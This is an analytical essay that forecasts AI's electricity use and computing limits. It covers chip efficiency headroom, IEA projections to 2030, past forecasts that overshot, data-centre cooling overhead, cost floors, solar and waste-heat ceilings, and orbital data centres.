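A physical limit on chips caps only the operations per joule. Suppose chip efficiency follows the logistic curve that Ord uses. Let g be the gain that the current trend would bring with no ceiling, and H the headroom today. For a given amount of computation, the ceiling then raises electricity use by a fraction

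extra electricity = (g − 1)/H

The table uses the pace since 2000, one doubling every 2.7 years (29% a year). For headroom, it uses the factor of 170 between NVIDIA's Rubin chip at 16 bits and the silicon limit.

| Years from now | Efficiency gain with no ceiling | Gain with the silicon ceiling | Extra electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6-fold | 3.6-fold | 1.5% |
| 10 | 13-fold | 12-fold | 7% |
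| 15 | 47-fold | 37-fold | 27% |
| 20 | 170-fold | 85-fold | 99% |
| 25 | 610-fold | 130-fold | 360% |

A forecaster can ignore the silicon limit when looking five years ahead, but ignoring it in a twenty-year forecast would halve the estimate of electricity use. Chip efficiency could still stall for some other reason long before it reaches that limit.

### Electricity and computing until 2030

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If the total in use grows at the same pace, it will rise 100-fold in five years. Chip efficiency would rise 3.6-fold over those five years, so AI would need 28 times as much electricity. If efficiency stopped improving, AI would need 100 times as much.

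A complete stop would therefore multiply demand by 3.6, while growth in computation multiplies it by 100. At the current pace, computation grows 3.6-fold in about 17 months. SEMI, a trade association for the chip industry, estimates that the compute used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, so it would grow 3.6-fold in less than a year.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects electricity use to grow much more slowly. Data centres of all kinds used 1.75 exajoules in 2025, or about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), according to *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026). The IEA projects roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That is growth of 16% a year. Growth in 2025 was about the same, measured from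 the IEA's earlier figure of 415 TWh for 2024, which the Hitachi Research Institute cites.

AI would account for about three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's November 2026 article *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Forethought estimated in early 2025 that AI used 10% to 20% of data-centre electricity. If the higher figure is right, AI used about 100 TWh in 2025 and would use about 480 TWh in 2030, a fivefold rise. A 28-fold rise would bring AI's use to about 2,700 TWh, nearly three times the IEA's projection for all data centres.

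The IEA expects slower growth because of supply bottlenecks. Asianet Newsable lists delays in connecting data centres to the grid and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. Developers have announced projects that need far more power than grids can currently deliver. According to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand. If they drew that much power constantly, they would use about 440 TWh a year, or 85% of the increase the IEA projects for all data centres. None of these bottlenecks depends on how far chips are from a physical limit.

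If supply determines how much electricity AI gets, chip efficiency determines how much computing that electricity provides.

| By 2030 | Efficiency keeps improving | Efficiency stops improving |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity needed for 100 times as much computation | 28-fold | 100-fold |
| Computation possible with five times as much electricity | 18-fold | 5-fold |

With a fivefold rise in electricity, AI computation would grow by 78% a year if chips keep getting more efficient and by 38% if they don't. So if efficiency gains stopped, the electricity forecast would stay almost the same, but computation would grow about half as fast.

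More efficient chips can increase electricity use. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers will spend any savings on more computation, because models that reason at length keep improving with more of it. Cheaper steam power similarly increased coal use in the nineteenth century. A forecaster who holds computation fixed while varying efficiency may therefore overstate how much electricity better chips save.

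### Two forecasts that overshot

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted in Forbes that half of America's electric grid would power "the digital-Internet economy within the next decade". They estimated that the internet already used 8% of the country's electricity, and that all computers and chips, including their manufacture, used 13%. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article and the dispute that followed.

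Huber and Mills started from figures that were much too high. They assumed that a typical personal computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts. *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (Koomey 2000) puts a computer and monitor at 150 to 200 watts, based on measurements. Koomey, an energy analyst at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found that making and running all office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3% of American electricity. Growth in total electricity sales had also slowed, from 2.6% a year between 1985 and 1995 to 2.1% afterwards, although the internet was spreading rapidly.

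Going from 13% of the grid to half in ten years would nearly quadruple computing's share. The same increase from Koomey's 3% would give 12%, so the wrong starting point inflated the forecast by a factor of four. The growth rate was also too high. NASEO, an association of American state energy officials, compares the Forbes prediction with a later finding that data centres used about 2% of the country's electricity by 2010. That figure leaves out home and office computers, but adding them would not bring the total near half.

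For a long time, gains in efficiency nearly offset the growth in demand for computing. Wiesner and colleagues cite estimates that the world's data centres did 6.5 times as much computation in 2018 as in 2010 with only 6% more electricity. On those figures, computation grew by 26% a year and efficiency by 25%. Huber and Mills had expected demand to outrun efficiency, even though their article cites an industry forecast of large efficiency gains. Leading chips were forecast to go from 21 million transistors at 400 megahertz to 1.4 billion at 1,800 megahertz within about a decade, while power rose only from 90 to 175 watts. Multiplying transistors by clock speed gives a 150-fold gain per watt.

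In 2015 the American chip industry warned that "computing will not be sustainable by 2040" because it would need more energy than the world produces. The University of Glasgow's *Low carbon and sustainable computing* traces the sentence to *Rebooting the IT Revolution*, a report by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Semiconductor Research Corporation, which called for a government research programme. Power Magazine's *Computers May Need More Power than the World Can Generate by 2040* puts world energy production, the basis for the comparison, at 8.6 × 10^20 joules a year.

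The calculation extended the growth of computation for 25 years but held the energy per operation constant. If efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, it would instead rise about 600-fold. Extrapolating back from the H100 puts 2015 chips a factor of roughly 1,200 below the silicon limit on efficiency, so they could have improved about 400-fold by 2040 even on a logistic curve. This headroom didn't guarantee such gains, but it showed that the 2040 date depended on assuming no improvement in efficiency when there was plenty of room for it.

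To use 8.6 × 10^20 joules in 2040, data centres would have to increase their electricity use by 51% a year from 2025. If their use kept growing at the pace the IEA projects until 2030, they would reach less than 2% of that amount in 2040. Phones and home computers would add to the total, but not enough to make up the difference.

The industry repeated the warning in 2020 with less extreme numbers, projecting that computing would take about 10% of the world's energy production by the early 2030s (*The need for energy-efficient computing*, 2022). The IEA's 1,000 TWh for 2030 equals 0.6% of the world's energy supply in 2025, or 1.4% after counting the energy lost in generating and delivering electricity. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) called for new kinds of computing more than a million times as energy-efficient, which is thousands of times beyond what silicon could achieve.

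Both warnings may have overshot because they were partly arguments for a policy. Mills wrote the underlying report for a group linked to coal producers, and the chip industry wanted research funding. Electricity use stayed flat between 2010 and 2018 because computation grew no faster than efficiency, but forecasters shouldn't expect that always to hold. AI computation now grows 2.5-fold a year while efficiency grows about 1.3-fold, and data-centre electricity use has more than doubled since 2018.

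### A limit that did predict the end of gains

Data centres also use electricity for cooling and for converting power to the right voltage. Engineers measure this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = electricity used by the whole site ÷ electricity used by its computers

The lowest possible value is 1.0, at which all the energy goes to the computers. Google's data centres averaged about 1.2 in 2008 and about 1.1 by the mid-2010s, mainly because engineers let the machines run warmer and replaced refrigeration with outside air and evaporating water. Wiesner and colleagues report that the largest sites have since levelled off near 1.1.

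In 2008, Google's figure and the floor were enough to predict that lower overhead would never cut a site's electricity use by more than another 17%. From 1.1, engineers can save at most another 9%. Even perfect cooling would offset only about eight months of growth at the IEA's projected rate.

Distance from the limit is a good predictor here because overhead is a loss, and no new design can make it negative. But it would have predicted the average site less well. In surveys by the Uptime Institute, which advises the industry, average PUE fell from about 2.5 in 2007 to between 1.5 and 1.7 in the mid-2010s and has stayed in that range. Owners of older and smaller buildings could still save a third of their electricity, but many don't find it worth the cost of rebuilding.

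The chip industry's 2015 report did not account for the effect of this floor. According to Power Magazine, the report predicted that an average data centre in 2040 would use more than 2 TWh a year, including 0.5 TWh for cooling. That implies a PUE of about 1.3, which is worse than the largest sites already achieve.

Wiesner and colleagues conclude that both hardware and buildings are approaching physical limits, so total energy use will follow demand more directly. Their argument is sound for buildings, since the largest sites have a headroom of 1.1. But they mistake slower progress in chips for a nearby limit, when Rubin has a headroom of 150 to 310 even against the limit for silicon.

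### The price of a computation in the 2040s

Electricity prices set a minimum cost for computing. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^7 joules. The silicon limit for 16-bit arithmetic is 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, so a dollar's worth of electricity could pay for at most about 10^22 operations. An H100 performs 5 × 10^19 operations with the same amount of electricity.

| Computation | Electricity with H100s | Electricity at the silicon limit |
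|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP a second for a year (central estimate for one brain) | $600 | $3 |
| 10^26 FLOP (more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed) | $2 million | $10,000 |
| 10^28 FLOP (Forethought's assumption for the first full AI researcher) | $200 million | $1 million |

Today chips cost much more than the electricity they use, about ten times as much for an H100 at 2023 prices. Running constantly at full speed for five years, an H100 would perform about 5 × 10^18 operations per dollar spent on the chip and its electricity. That figure could improve 2,200-fold before the total cost reaches the electricity floor.

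At Epoch AI's rate for chip performance per dollar, 0.17 OOM (48%) a year, covering that distance from 2023 would take about 20 years. But electricity would start to slow the fall in computing prices before then. Performance per dollar grows faster than performance per joule, so electricity makes up a rising share of the cost of computing, and on current trends it would cost as much as the chips around 2040. From then on, the price of computing would fall more slowly, and chips approaching the silicon limit would slow it further. Extending today's price trend to 2050 would therefore give a much lower price than silicon chips could achieve at this electricity price.

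This cost floor is less firm than the physical limit it is based on. Electricity at 2 cents per kilowatt-hour would lower it fivefold, and 4-bit arithmetic would lower it 16-fold. Memory and cooling would raise it. Better software also reduces the arithmetic needed for a given ability, so the cost of that ability can fall even after the cost per operation reaches its floor.

The same limit constrains how long training runs can keep growing. Ho and colleagues calculate that silicon chips at their limit could perform about 10^35 operations a year if they used as much energy as the world did in 2021. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that energy would cost around $14 trillion. Training runs that grew fivefold a year from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP would reach this size in 2037. Growth must therefore slow before then, unless something much more efficient replaces silicon. A shortage of money or power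 stations will probably slow it much sooner.

### How much more energy AI could capture

Forethought estimates that chip production could grow by 5 orders of magnitude before it runs out of energy on Earth, and by another 9 if AI could use all the Sun's output. The estimate multiplies three factors that readers can check against known energy flows.

| Factor | Forethought's estimate | Check |
|---|---|---|
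| AI's share of electricity | From 0.1–0.3% to 10–30%, or 100-fold | AI used 5.5 to 11 gigawatts on average in 2025. A hundred times that is 16% to 31% of today's world supply |
| Solar energy captured on Earth | 3,000 times today's energy supply | Sunlight reaching Earth is about 9,000 times today's supply |
| Capturing all the Sun's output | A billionfold more | About 4 × 10^26 watts, or seven billion times the previous level |

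The first two factors multiply to 300,000, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds down to 5. It also rounds down the last factor, by nearly a full order of magnitude.

The hundredfold increase in AI's share is large but plausible, since it would leave at least 70% of electricity for other uses. The 3,000-fold increase would be much harder to achieve. If it applies to electricity alone, the world would need about 10,500 terawatts. Sunlight at the surface averages roughly 185 watts per square metre over day and night, which a 25% efficient solar panel would convert into 46 watts of electricity. Supplying 10,500 terawatts would require covering about 45% of the planet with panels, or one and a half times its land area.

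Panels on 5% of the land would supply about 340 terawatts, or 100 times today's electricity. With the same hundredfold rise in AI's share, that leaves room for about 4 OOMs of growth. The estimate is therefore reasonable as a physical limit, but land use would probably stop growth at least one OOM earlier.

The IEA's projection implies that AI's electricity use will grow about 38% a year until 2030. At that pace, a 300,000-fold increase would take 39 years. At 15% a year, the rate that Nachtrieb and Smith suggest for electricity use in general, it would take 90 years.

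### Waste heat

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses ends up as heat. Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, at a rate per square metre of

σT^4

where σ is a constant and T is the temperature at which the planet radiates, about 255 K. If people release more heat, the planet warms until it radiates the extra amount.

In their speculative essay *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) expect heat to become AI's main constraint within decades. They distinguish solar and wind power, which redirect energy the planet already receives from sunlight, from fossil and nuclear fuels, which release additional heat.

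The heat added by human energy use is still small. The world's energy supply averages 19 terawatts, or 0.037 watts per square metre of the planet's surface, while the planet absorbs about 240 watts per square metre of sunlight. A hundredfold increase in energy supply, if it came from fuel, would add 3.7 watts per square metre, about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. By the formula, the planet would have to warm by about 1 °C to radiate that away. Water vapour and melting ice amplify the warming, so the eventual rise would be nearer 3 °C. Zhu and Zhu warn that ecosystems could collapse abruptly at some lower level of added heat, but they don't estimate that level.

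This is a limit on power, and its effect on AI depends on the source of the electricity. At Forethought's earthbound ceiling, AI would use around 2,500 terawatts. Nuclear plants that turn a third of their heat into electricity would release 7,500 terawatts of heat to supply that, or 15 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. That is four times the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, so nuclear power could not take AI to this ceiling without drastic warming.

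Solar power causes less warming, but it can still cause some. Suppose a desert reflects 35% of the sunlight that reaches it, and panels reflect only 10% and convert 25% to electricity. The area covered by panels then absorbs 90% of the sunlight instead of 65%, so the added heat equals the electricity produced. Panels over dark ocean would add almost no heat.

Once heat limits how much power people can use, computation can grow only by becoming more energy-efficient. A hundred times today's energy supply, all spent on 16-bit arithmetic at the silicon limit, would allow about 2 × 10^37 operations a year. The 10^40 that *Explosive growth from AI automation* considers possible on Earth would require chips about 600 times more efficient than that limit, which is still well short of Landauer's limit.

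### Data centres in orbit

A data centre in orbit would release its heat directly into space, avoiding Earth's waste-heat limit. It would also need no land or grid connection. In an orbit with constant sunlight, a 25%-efficient solar panel produces about 340 watts per square metre, seven times the average on the ground.

There is no air or water to carry heat away, so the site has to cool itself with radiators. Zhu and Zhu expect these to span several square kilometres for gigawatts of computing. By the formula above, a radiator at 330 K (57 °C) that emits from both sides at 90% of the ideal rate gives off about 1,200 watts per square metre. One gigawatt would therefore need about 0.8 square kilometres of radiators, ignoring the heat they absorb from the Sun and Earth, and almost 3 square kilometres of solar panels. Radiators are a serious engineering problem, but they need less area than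 the panels.

Launching the equipment also heats the Earth. Zhu and Zhu point out that an orbital data centre must run long enough to make up for this. If a rocket burns 10 kilograms of methane for each kilogram it delivers, and the data centre weighs 10 kilograms per kilowatt, the launch releases 5 billion joules per kilowatt. That is as much heat as the data centre would give off in about two months. On these assumptions, heat from launches would not be a major obstacle, although the cost of launches might be.

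Orbital data centers would change forecasts to 2030 very little. They would avoid the wait for grid connections, but they would need the same scarce memory and packaged chips as data centers on the ground, and companies would first have to build and launch them in large numbers.

In the very long run, deep space could also lower Landauer's limit, because a computer far from the Sun can stay very cold without a refrigerator. Gurses uses the temperature of the sky, 2.7 K, as the reference, at which erasing a bit takes about a hundredth of the energy it needs at 300 K. But the heat a radiator emits per unit area is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. A computer at 75 K could erase four times as many bits per joule as one at 300 K, but would need 64 times the radiator area to erase bits at the same rate. A lower limit would matter only for chips already close to it.

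Using all the Sun's output would require surrounding it with collectors. Growing from Forethought's earthbound ceiling to that level requires about 33 doublings, which would take about 33 years if the machinery doubled every year and about 330 if it doubled every ten years. The doubling time depends on how quickly factories can build more factories, which a forecaster can't work out from the Sun's output.
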